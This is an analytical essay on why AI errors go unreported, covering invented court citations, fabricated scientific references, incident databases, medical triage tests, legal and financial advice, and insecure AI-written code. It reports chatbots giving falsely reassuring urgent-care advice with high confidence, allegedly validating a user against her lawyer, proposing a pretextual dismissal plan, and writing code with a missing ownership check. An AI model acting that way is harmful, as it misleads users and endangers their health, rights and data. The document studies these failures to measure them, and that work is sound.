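reports(c) = errors(c) × chance of recognition(c) × chance of attribution(c) × chance of reporting(c)

An error has a chance of being linked to an AI output only if someone has recognised it, and a chance of being reported only if someone has also made that link.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 coding errors and 1,000 medical errors in a year. Users recognise half of the coding errors but only 2% of the medical errors. For both types, they trace 80% of the errors they recognise to the AI system, and they report 10% of those. The next year, the developer cuts coding errors to 100 and does nothing about medical errors.

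| | Errors | Recognised | Attributed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first year | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 40 |
| Medical, first year | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Coding, second year | 100 | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Medical, second year | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 1.6 |

In the first year, coding accounts for half of the errors and 96% of the reports, so a developer who went by the reports would work on coding. In the second year, reports fall by about 87%, from 41.6 to 5.6, while errors fall by only 45%, from 2,000 to 1,100. Judged by reports alone, the improvement looks about twice as large as it is. If medical errors had doubled over the same period, reports would still have fallen by 83%, even though total errors would have risen.

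### Why reweighting cannot recover what nobody recognises

An analyst who knew all three chances could correct the count, but the correction would be imprecise when there are few reports. In the example, a medical error has a 0.16% chance of being reported (0.02 × 0.8 × 0.1), so the analyst would count each report as 625 errors. The year's 1,000 medical errors would produce an average of 1.6 reports. If users report errors independently of one another, there is about a one in five chance of no medical reports in a year, and the analyst would then estimate that there were no errors. Three reports would give an estimate of 1,875.

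More reports would reduce this kind of noise, but they wouldn't show how often people recognise errors. An average of 1.6 reports a year is equally consistent with 1,000 medical errors that people recognise 2% of the time, 200 that they recognise 10% of the time, or 10,000 that they recognise 0.2% of the time. The analyst has to estimate the recognition rate another way, for example by having doctors check a random sample of the answers.

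If nobody ever recognises a type of error, the expected number of reports of it is zero, however often it occurs. Reweighting can't correct for this, because it only multiplies the reports that exist.

A single category can hide the same problem. "Coding errors" might include both crashes, which users nearly always notice, and security holes, which they almost never notice. If an analyst doubles the number of reported errors to account for the half that users missed, the adjusted total will include twice as many crashes but still hardly any security holes.

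### Complaints about software

Potts and Sudhof had AI models label ChatGPT conversations, and found that people objected to failures more in software than elsewhere. They compared how often each type of failure occurred in each subject with how often it would have occurred if the two were unrelated. Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest link with visible failures. They attribute this to the ease of testing code and the expertise of many of the people who ask for it. The confidence trap, in which the user accepts a wrong answer, was linked more with subjects that depend on factual knowledge.

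This fits the model, but the evidence is fairly weak. The study's measure can exaggerate differences between subjects, and the contrasts shrink when expressed as plain percentages. The comparison also doesn't adjust for conversation length, and if programmers tend to write more messages, they have more chances to object. Medicine was not among the ten subjects, so the medical half of the worked example remains untested.

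Public complaints follow a similar pattern. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort about 53,000 Reddit posts and comments on seven chatbots by the kind of risk they described. Failures of performance and accuracy came up most often, and users' concerns differed from the risks that technical studies emphasise. People may complain most about poor performance because they can see it, but it may also be the most common problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often each kind of error occurs, whether or not anyone complains.

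### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was an injury claim against an airline. After the opposing lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, also made up by ChatGPT. The judge fined them $5,000.

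Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, collects such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system invented. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

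Users seldom come forward. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 of the database's US cases involving lawyers, and in all of them the opposing lawyers, the court or both had identified the errors. Pfefferkorn does not say how many each identified, and Charlotin's table lists the AI tool and the penalty but not who found the error. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, opposing lawyers often point out the fakes and judges sometimes discover them.

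In a foreclosure appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer found six non-existent cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's side called them formatting errors and cited more, bringing the total to 23 fake citations. But opposing lawyers can also miss fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases, and one judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the problem.

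All three chances in the model are unusually high for an invented legal case. The opposing side benefits from finding it, and a search of a legal database can usually show whether the case exists. Once a lawyer or judge knows it doesn't, AI is an obvious possible source. The judge may then describe the episode in a public ruling, which serves as the report. By contrast, when a patient follows a wrong answer about a medicine, no opponent is reading the chat to look for errors.

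Counts of court cases involving AI-invented citations are incomplete. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database held 1,058 US cases, while two legal research services had marked fewer rulings as discussing such citations (889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw). In one Kansas case, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained anything invented, but Charlotin's automated checker found at least two invented items.

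People who represent themselves account for about 60% of the US cases and 64% of a British collection that Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee cautions that these shares do not show which groups make more errors. He also quotes a call for "extreme caution" with case citations from people who have no lawyer. If judges act on that advice, they will find more of this group's errors, and its share of the reports will rise even if its share of the errors doesn't.

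### Subtler legal errors and the fall in reports

Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to recognise. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors found in real filings into five types: the case does not exist, its name and reference number belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quotation is inaccurate, or the ruling does not support the point. The researchers planted errors of each type in extracts from real briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. The best system reliably caught non-existent cases and mismatched names, but it found only 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. The test covered AI systems rather than opposing lawyers, but a person would probably also find a misrepresented ruling harder to catch, because that means reading the case as well as looking it up.

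A weak argument may be even harder to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists "arguments that quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes. Opposing lawyers usually point out mistakes, but they have good reason to keep quiet about one that helps their side.

Reports of invented material have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the first seven or so weeks of the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. He may well be right about invented cases, but the number of reports also depends on how many people use AI to write filings. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model, from late 2023 to late 2025, draft the same 92 legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or mismatched fell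 from about 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Although the models improved a great deal overall, the number of known filings with invented citations kept growing over the same period, presumably because many more people were using AI in court.

The recent fall in reports is also weak evidence that subtler errors have become rarer. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) calls these errors difficult to discover. Reports could drop steeply because the most recognisable errors had become rarer, while the others stayed as common as before, as in the second year of the worked example.

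Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The model partly supports this view for invented cases in contested filings. Opponents and judges look for these errors and can easily confirm them, so a low count is reasonable evidence that they are rare. The count is much weaker evidence about AI-drafted contracts and wills, because twenty years may pass before anyone has a reason to challenge them.

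### The same error without an opponent

Scientists also cite sources that don't exist, but their readers have less reason to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that non-existent ones rose sharply after researchers widely adopted AI language models. Yin conservatively estimates that AI systems invented 146,932 references in 2025 alone. Checks by journals and by preprint sites, which publish papers before peer review, caught only a fraction of them.

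Yin's total can't be compared directly with Charlotin's, because one court case may involve a dozen fake citations and scientists cite far more sources than lawyers do. But Yin's count didn't depend on complaints. An audit can check whether references match real publications, and so estimate the number of errors, including those that every author, reviewer and reader missed. Few other AI errors are this easy to check in bulk. Most of the fake references probably hurt nobody, although Yin found that they give extra credit to scholars who are already prominent.

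### What incident databases collect

Incident databases cover a much wider range of harm, but they mostly depend on someone else recognising it first. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups news reports about the same event into one entry. Entries on its *Chatbots* page include a school stabbing in Finland, a lawsuit over a 15-year-old's suicide, and the helicopter rescue of a teenage hiker who had reportedly followed Claude's directions. In each case, the police, a family or a rescue team knew that something terrible or dangerous had happened before the database's editors did.

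The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that links news articles to events. AI writes the summary of each event and the reasons for classing it as an incident. Østergaard's group identified 38 Danish psychiatric patients whom chatbot use may have harmed, and the monitor counts them as one incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*. The entry also overstates the evidence by claiming that chatbot use "directly led" to worsening mental health, although the researchers had said they had not proved this.

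*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both sources with AIAAIC, an independent catalogue of incidents involving AI and other automated systems. It covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. All three sources rely mainly on news, legal and regulatory reports in English, so they share the bias towards acute, public events that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

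Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one main code for the harm to the individual child, where the reports allowed it. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, about a third of the total, while addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79. Their list of possible harms also included desensitisation, but no incident received that code, perhaps because there was never an event for a journalist to report.

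They warn against reading the ranking as evidence that sexualisation outweighs dependency or subtle persuasion, and they consider slow harms "likely under-counted". This is a plausible inference from how incidents come to public attention, but they could not estimate the size of the under-count because they had no separate measure of slow harm.

One case in Jiao and colleagues' data shows how a slow harm can get into the record. A 14-year-old boy spent months in a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI and then died by suicide. They coded the harm as loss of life because that was the reported outcome. If he had lived and only become more isolated, probably none of the three databases would have an entry about him.

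### Experts who don't report and publicity that adds reports

The worked example assumes, probably wrongly, that people report coding and medical errors equally often once they have traced them to AI. A programmer who finds a bug will usually fix it, or ask the AI to fix it, and carry on working. To cancel out their advantage in recognising errors, programmers would have to report the errors they recognise 25 times less often than patients do. That is quite possible, since hardly anyone would tell a public database about a missing bracket, while a poisoning might well prompt a complaint.

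The number of coding errors in a count therefore depends on its source. A programmer's request for a fix appears in the chat log, so a count based on conversations will include many coding errors, while an incident database will include very few. The coding failures on the AI Incident Database's page are dramatic ones, such as an OpenAI agent that reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory. Leaving out errors that experts fix also distorts a count of harms less than a count of failures. If the programmer repaired the bug before anyone used the program, the main harm was the programmer's lost time.

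Publicity can also push a count up. A commentary on the legal news site Above the Law argues that media attention has made judges too ready to punish AI-related mistakes. It says lawyers who misquoted or miscited a ruling seldom faced talk of sanctions before the AI cases became famous. If so, some of the growth in Charlotin's database came from judges writing about errors they would once have let pass. His own fame may also have brought in cases, because he relies partly on referrals and gave four or five interviews a week in the first six months.

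Attention can also lead people to blame AI for human mistakes, and the model leaves this out. Lee's British collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and he stresses that an entry does not prove that anybody used AI. When Liu and colleagues ran their checking system on briefs filed in state supreme courts before AI language models were available, it found several citation errors. A fuller model would add these mistaken reports to the true ones. They would distort the count most for errors that people rarely recognise, because those errors produce so few true reports. In the worked example, two mistaken reports a year would outnumber the true reports of medical errors.

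## Wrong medical, legal and personal advice that is acted on later

A made-up reference in a scientific paper can sit there for years without hurting anyone. Wrong advice about a medicine or a lawsuit is more dangerous, but it too does nothing until somebody acts on it. The number of people it injures is a product:

injuries = people who ask × chance that the advice is wrong × chance that they follow it × chance that following it injures them

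Researchers have tested how often chatbots give wrong advice and, in separate studies, how often people follow their advice. Hardly anyone has measured how often following wrong advice leads to injury, so any estimate of the total number of injuries is mostly guesswork.

### How many people follow a chatbot's advice

The most direct evidence comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population. Most of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered more questions two to three weeks later.

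Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because GPT-4o also gives advice about hobbies. People with the most severe problems followed the advice least often, but 62% of them still did. The rate hardly depended on how much was at stake. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which could be either an insight or a mistake.

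GPT-4o's advice made no lasting difference to how people felt. Straight after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the gap had gone by the follow-up. By then, about 6–8% of people in every group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. Without the control group, it would have been easy to blame the advice for these cases.

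But the trial measured well-being, not injury. Someone who stops taking a blood pressure pill on a chatbot's advice may feel fine for months. An injury that affects one person in 10,000 would also probably not have occurred in a trial of this size.

A second AI model checked every reply, and the system replaced any it flagged as harmful, so participants never saw the worst advice. Luettgau and colleagues later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, just under 1%, would have received at least one of these messages. The advice therefore rarely broke safety rules, and the trial can't show what people do with advice that does.

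Suppose 100,000 people had the same conversations without a filter. About 960 would get a potentially harmful reply. If they followed it as often as the participants followed advice in general, about 720 would act on it. About 7 of them would be harmed if the rate of harm were 1%, and 360 if it were 50%. The trial doesn't show which figure is more likely. It also dealt mostly with everyday problems, and chatbots are more likely to make errors that users can't detect when answering technical questions.

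### Medical advice that leaves something out

Error rates are higher for medical questions. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), Draelos and colleagues put 222 patients' questions to four models, including GPT-4o, and found that 5–13% of the answers were unsafe. Those models are now old, but tests of newer ones suggest that the most dangerous mistakes are usually omissions.

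*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. The AI systems wrote plans for the cases, and an automated grader compared the plans with the doctors' ratings. A plan counted as potentially causing severe harm if it included an action that all three doctors considered severely harmful or left out one that all three considered vital.

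The rate of such plans ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four AI tools that search the medical literature. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice would have produced a rate of 37%, because it leaves out everything. The worst system's rate was about two-thirds of that, and the best system's was less than a tenth.

Omissions are hard to notice because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. If a chatbot recommends the wrong medicine, the patient can look it up and a pharmacist may query it, but if it fails to mention a blood test, they have nothing to check. The damage is also harder to trace. Doctors could test for bromide in the man it had poisoned, but if a chatbot leaves out a warning sign and a cancer grows for another six months, the tumour looks like one that nobody could have caught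 sooner.

False reassurance also makes people stop looking further. Someone who reads that their chest pain is probably a strained muscle feels relieved and puts the phone away. If the pain goes away, the advice seems right, even if it was reckless to give it without asking more questions.

The 24.6% figure probably overstates the danger. The grader was strict, and often counted a step as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well add unprompted. The cases also came from doctors' questions, mostly about puzzling but non-urgent problems, so the results may not apply to patients who ask for themselves. A patient would give a chatbot less information than these doctors did, and would be less able to fill in what it left out.

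Doctors don't reliably fill in missing steps. In a randomised study of 101 American physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but that the physicians often left out appropriate steps it had suggested.

### Emergencies that chatbots underrate

Researchers can directly test whether a chatbot gives false reassurance by telling someone in an emergency that they can wait. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, describes the first independent test of ChatGPT Health, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the group's medical school.

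A study tested ChatGPT Health on 60 medical scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, their insurance, or whether someone was playing down the symptoms. Three doctors decided how urgent each scenario was. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases that the doctors classed as emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, Pulse Today reported.

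The exact figure was 51.6%. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it comes from just four of the 60 scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Of the 33 wrong answers, 28 concerned asthma. A doctor who reviewed cases for the replication did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

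Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four scenarios to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format:

| How the researchers asked | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| A patient's wording, with an answer in the model's own words | 50% |
| A patient's wording, with a one-letter answer | 21% |

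The 50% figure is less alarming than it looks because every one of those misses was advice to see a doctor the same day. The advice often included going straight to the emergency department if, for example, a home glucose test came back high. The four-point scale had no category for this, so the graders put it under "within 24–48 hours". Most patients who followed the advice would have reached a doctor within hours.

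This doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. The comparison also used only the basic version of each scenario. ChatGPT Health missed just one of the four basic versions, so most of its errors came from versions with altered details. Details that should make no difference do seem to sway some models. In a smaller test with all 16 versions of two scenarios, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus did so in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 diabetic ones.

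A larger test of psychiatric cases found fewer missed emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, but with so few misses, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. In all 23, the chatbot recommended care within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. It had often identified that the person was deteriorating badly, but recommended less urgent care because there was no active suicidal intent or violence.

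The researchers asked the chatbots to rate their own confidence, and the ratings were high in every missed emergency, so a user would have had no hint that the answer was doubtful.

About 97% of the chatbots' errors were overcautious. Too much caution has drawbacks, such as a night in a waiting room or a bill, but it usually brings the person to someone who can correct the mistake. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because each message contained every relevant fact and ran to about 560 words. People in a crisis seldom write so fully, and someone with psychosis may not mention the most important symptom because they don't think they are ill. But a chatbot that asked follow-up questions might do better than these single replies suggest.

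All of these patients were imaginary, so the tests can't show how many real people waited at home and came to harm.

### Legal mistakes that surface years later

Legal errors can stay hidden even longer, because people often find out what rights they have only when they try to use them. A worker who has missed the deadline for challenging a dismissal learns this when a tribunal rejects the claim. Someone who has signed away a right in a settlement may not realise this until they try to sue. By then, they may have forgotten that a chatbot advised them.

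A faulty will usually comes to light after the person who consulted the chatbot has died. Myerson's *Can AI Draft a Legally Binding Will?*, a law firm's guide for clients in the UK, explains that the person making the will must sign it in front of two independent adult witnesses who do not stand to inherit. An AI system can draft the text correctly but fail to mention this requirement. Myerson also cites a 2026 survey by STEP, a professional body for inheritance specialists, in which 15% of practitioners had found mistakes in AI-drafted wills and 7% had seen invalid ones. Because these are percentages of practitioners, not wills, they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Most AI-drafted wills have presumably not taken effect yet, so any mistakes in them may still be undiscovered.

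Small tests suggest that chatbots fairly often make potentially harmful errors when answering ordinary people's legal questions. *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* describes a pilot by Georgia Appleseed, a legal charity that helps families in disputes with schools. The charity put four questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two staff members and an AI model rated the twelve answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Individual raters flagged five answers as potentially harmful, meaning that a parent who followed them could miss a deadline, waive a right or weaken her position. Twelve answers are far too few for a reliable rate, and the charity has its own chatbot to promote. But its attorney's most common objection, that the chatbots should have told the parents to get legal help, seems fair.

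Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a September 2025 test in which the British consumer organisation asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and travel. Gemini advised a customer to withhold money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract. Two other tools suggested that people with slow broadband could leave any contract without a penalty, although this is true only for contracts with companies that have signed a voluntary code. In a survey of about 4,200 adults, 12% said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice.

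A chatbot can also go wrong by answering before it has the facts it needs. *LexPilot* (2026) tested language models on civil law questions from Chinese laypeople who had left out essential details. The models frequently gave general advice without discussing what was missing, or predicted the verdict anyway, where a lawyer would have asked for the details. The user is unlikely to spot the problem because they don't know which facts matter. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers questions about leases, counts answering too soon as a separate failure, since the system may be wrong to give even a plausible answer.

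Wrong legal answers also tend to look well founded. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that only 1.6% of the legal provisions that models cited did not exist, while 45.2% were real but did not fit the question. Looking up citations has exposed many invented cases in court, but a user who looked up one of these ill-fitting provisions would find that it exists and be reassured.

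People seem quite ready to act on AI advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found in experiments that participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer. They may have mistaken the model's more complicated language for expertise.

People who prefer an AI's legal advice to a lawyer's may be right to do so. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), every AI model scored higher than a human expert on advice about a consumer complaint, though the test involved only one expert and one scenario. Legal Cheek reports a larger test of legal research in which AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy and lawyers 71%. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly those that depended on context or on the law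 of several jurisdictions.

### People who followed a chatbot into a legal dispute

In *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co*, a man used ChatGPT to prepare a claim against his former employer. The Fair Work Commission, an Australian employment tribunal, called the claim "hopeless" and refused to extend the deadline. He had filed it almost two and a half years after the job ended, according to a summary by Fair Work Mate (2025). ChatGPT did not cause the delay, and it had told him to consult a lawyer or a union representative, but he didn't.

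In a pending American lawsuit filed in March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life seeks $10.3 million from OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT validated a woman's doubts about her lawyer. She had settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. By Nippon's account, reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, her lawyer reminded her that the settlement was final, and she then turned to ChatGPT. She dismissed the lawyer, and a judge refused to reopen the case. She then filed dozens of further motions, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026). The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence* reports that OpenAI said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever".

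Even people with good lawyers can follow a chatbot's advice over theirs. QLS Proctor's *the price of free legal advice* (2026) describes how Changhan Kim, the head of the video game company Krafton, wanted to avoid a projected $191.8 million payout to the founders of a studio the company had bought. His legal team warned him that dismissing the founders on a pretext would not cancel the debt and could lead to a lawsuit. ChatGPT gave him a plan that included such a dismissal, and Krafton followed most of it.

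Two of the three users in these cases had heard a lawyer's objection before they went ahead, so it is hard to say how much of the harm was unseen. The advice came to light because it led to a legal fight. If a chatbot wrongly tells a sacked worker that he has no claim, he files nothing and there is no ruling. There seems to be no well-documented public case of someone losing a right because a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline. Such losses may be rare, but few people would work out the cause if it happened to them.

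After her son was suspended for fighting, a mother got advice from ChatGPT that the school had probably broken federal law by not testing him for a learning disability, along with a draft letter threatening legal action. Before sending it, she called Georgia Appleseed, which concluded that the legal argument was wrong. Sending the letter would likely have strained her relations with her son's teachers for years, and that harm would not have appeared in any court record.

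### Small financial errors that compound

Wrong tax advice is more likely to go unnoticed when it makes people pay too much tax. When the consumer group Which? asked AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed that the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000, and gave advice that could lead someone to exceed it. The tax office has a reason to pursue that mistake, but much less reason to chase people who pay more tax than they owe. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) points out that someone who doesn't know they qualify for a tax credit may never hear of it from a chatbot, and nobody will realise that they have lost the money.

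Errors in advice about long-term saving are harder still to notice, because each year's loss is small. Suppose someone saves $5,000 at the end of every year for 40 years, and the investments grow by 5% a year after inflation. They will end up with:

5,000 × (1.05⁴⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $604,000

Now suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that holds the same investments but charges half a percentage point more in fees. Growth falls to 4.5% a year:

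5,000 × (1.045⁴⁰ − 1) / 0.045 ≈ $535,000

The mistake costs $69,000, or 11% of the final sum. But the fund charges only about $25 extra in the first full year, and after ten years the saver is about $1,400 behind. Share prices can easily move by 10% in a year, so the saver would have to compare the fees to notice the loss. Putting too little into shares has a similar effect. If shares return five percentage points more than bonds, holding ten percentage points less in shares also reduces growth by half a percentage point a year, though it lowers risk too.

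For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about spending and investing. They then simulated people who asked such questions every year of their adult lives from the age of 22 and did exactly what GPT-5.2 told them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

The advice was mostly good and would have moved most respondents closer to what economic theory recommends. More than 99% of the simulated people invested in shares, almost entirely through diversified funds, and virtually everyone over 30 had substantial savings. For the most part, the chatbots didn't tell people what they wanted to hear, although Choukhmane and colleagues had thought they might.

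The weaknesses were subtler. After losing a job, the simulated people cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings. They also spent too little in retirement. A real retiree who did this might never learn that she could have afforded to visit her grandchildren more often. Their mix of investments drifted with the market because GPT-5.2 seldom told them to rebalance.

The advice also differed between groups. Average wealth at retirement was around 5% higher when the questions came from men, from people who knew more about finance, or from people who had used AI for financial advice before. GPT-5.2 recommended a smaller proportion of stocks in reply to women's questions. About two-thirds of this gap arose because women asked different questions, and the rest because GPT-5.2 gave different advice when the researchers labelled the same question as coming from a woman. Investing less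 in stocks is not always a mistake, but a woman could not tell from her own conversation that a man would have got a different answer.

The simulated savers follow all the advice they are given, but real savers would ignore some of it. Real savers would also start from different habits, which in some cases matter more than the errors in the advice. Someone who put the same $5,000 a year into an account that only kept up with inflation would retire with $200,000. If a chatbot persuaded them to buy the overpriced fund instead, they would retire with $335,000 more, though still $69,000 less than with the best advice.

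## Generated code that works but is insecure

Insecure code can go unnoticed for even longer than an overpriced fund, because it does everything its user asked for. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for a web page where customers can view their invoices, and the tool writes this:

```
def show_invoice(user, number):
    invoice = database.find(number)
    return invoice
```

A customer logs in, opens invoice 1041 and sees what she bought. But the code doesn't check whose invoice it is, so if she changes the number in the web address to 1040, she will see another customer's name, address and purchases. One more line of code that refuses the request unless the invoice belongs to the user would prevent this.

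Developers mostly check programs with functional tests, which check that ordinary requests return the expected results. A functional test of this page would log in as Ana, request her invoice and pass. A security test would check whether Ana can also open Ben's. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out that code needs both kinds of test, because an AI tool can make a program secure by removing something the user needs. For example, a page that never showed anyone an invoice would pass the security test.

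The invoice page will never crash, so its owner has no reason to complain to anyone.

### Experiments with programmers and models

In an early experiment, Perry and colleagues gave some programmers an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Programmers with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*. People who trusted the assistant less and reworded their requests produced fewer flaws. But Schreiber and Tippe (2025) note in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that another user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, found that people with AI help wrote more secure code.

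Newer models are much better at writing code that works, but the security of that code has improved less. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit code with little supervision. Depending on the model, the agents' programs passed the functional tests 73.6% to 91.3% of the time. No model passed both the functional and the security tests more than 25.1% of the time. For every model, at least 48% of the attempts produced code that worked but failed the security tests.

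The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on a rule nobody had stated. The invoice page has this kind of flaw. Its owner never said that customers may see only their own invoices, because the rule seemed too obvious to mention. Giving the agents more turns didn't make their code more secure.

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has tracked more than 100 models and found that their code passes its security checks 56% of the time on average (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). Trent (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* that the average was 55% a year earlier, although nearly all of the code now compiles. GPT-5.5 scored highest in the summer tests, at 68%. Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking by late October, when Fadilpašić (2026) described progress as slow in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing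 security checks*.

These percentages come from tasks in which a known mistake is possible, so they don't mean that half or three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. Plenty of ordinary code has nothing to do with passwords, payments or private data. On the other hand, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that security tests can prove that a hole exists but not that there are none. The paper focuses on how agents search existing code for parts to reuse and can carry old flaws into new code. When an agent copies a flaw that a person wrote, it is not obvious whom to blame.

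### How researchers decide that AI wrote the code

To measure how much insecure AI-generated code people put into use, researchers have to study real projects and identify which parts AI wrote. The results depend heavily on how they identify those parts.

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a detector that judges from the code itself whether AI wrote it. They applied it to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The detector marked 25% to 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the programming language.

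The detector was right only 72% of the time in the researchers' own test. Their figures imply that it recognised about 72% of AI-written files and wrongly marked about 29% of human-written ones, so:

share marked as AI = 0.72 × true AI share + 0.29 × true human share

If people had written every file, the detector would still have marked 29% of them as AI-written. It marked 25.4% of the Java files and 27.3% of the C files, so those results are consistent with no AI-written code. For TypeScript, where it marked 45.4%, the formula gives a true share of just under 40%. The detector also put AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. This may be because the researchers took their examples of human code from 2008 to 2010, and people's code has changed since then.

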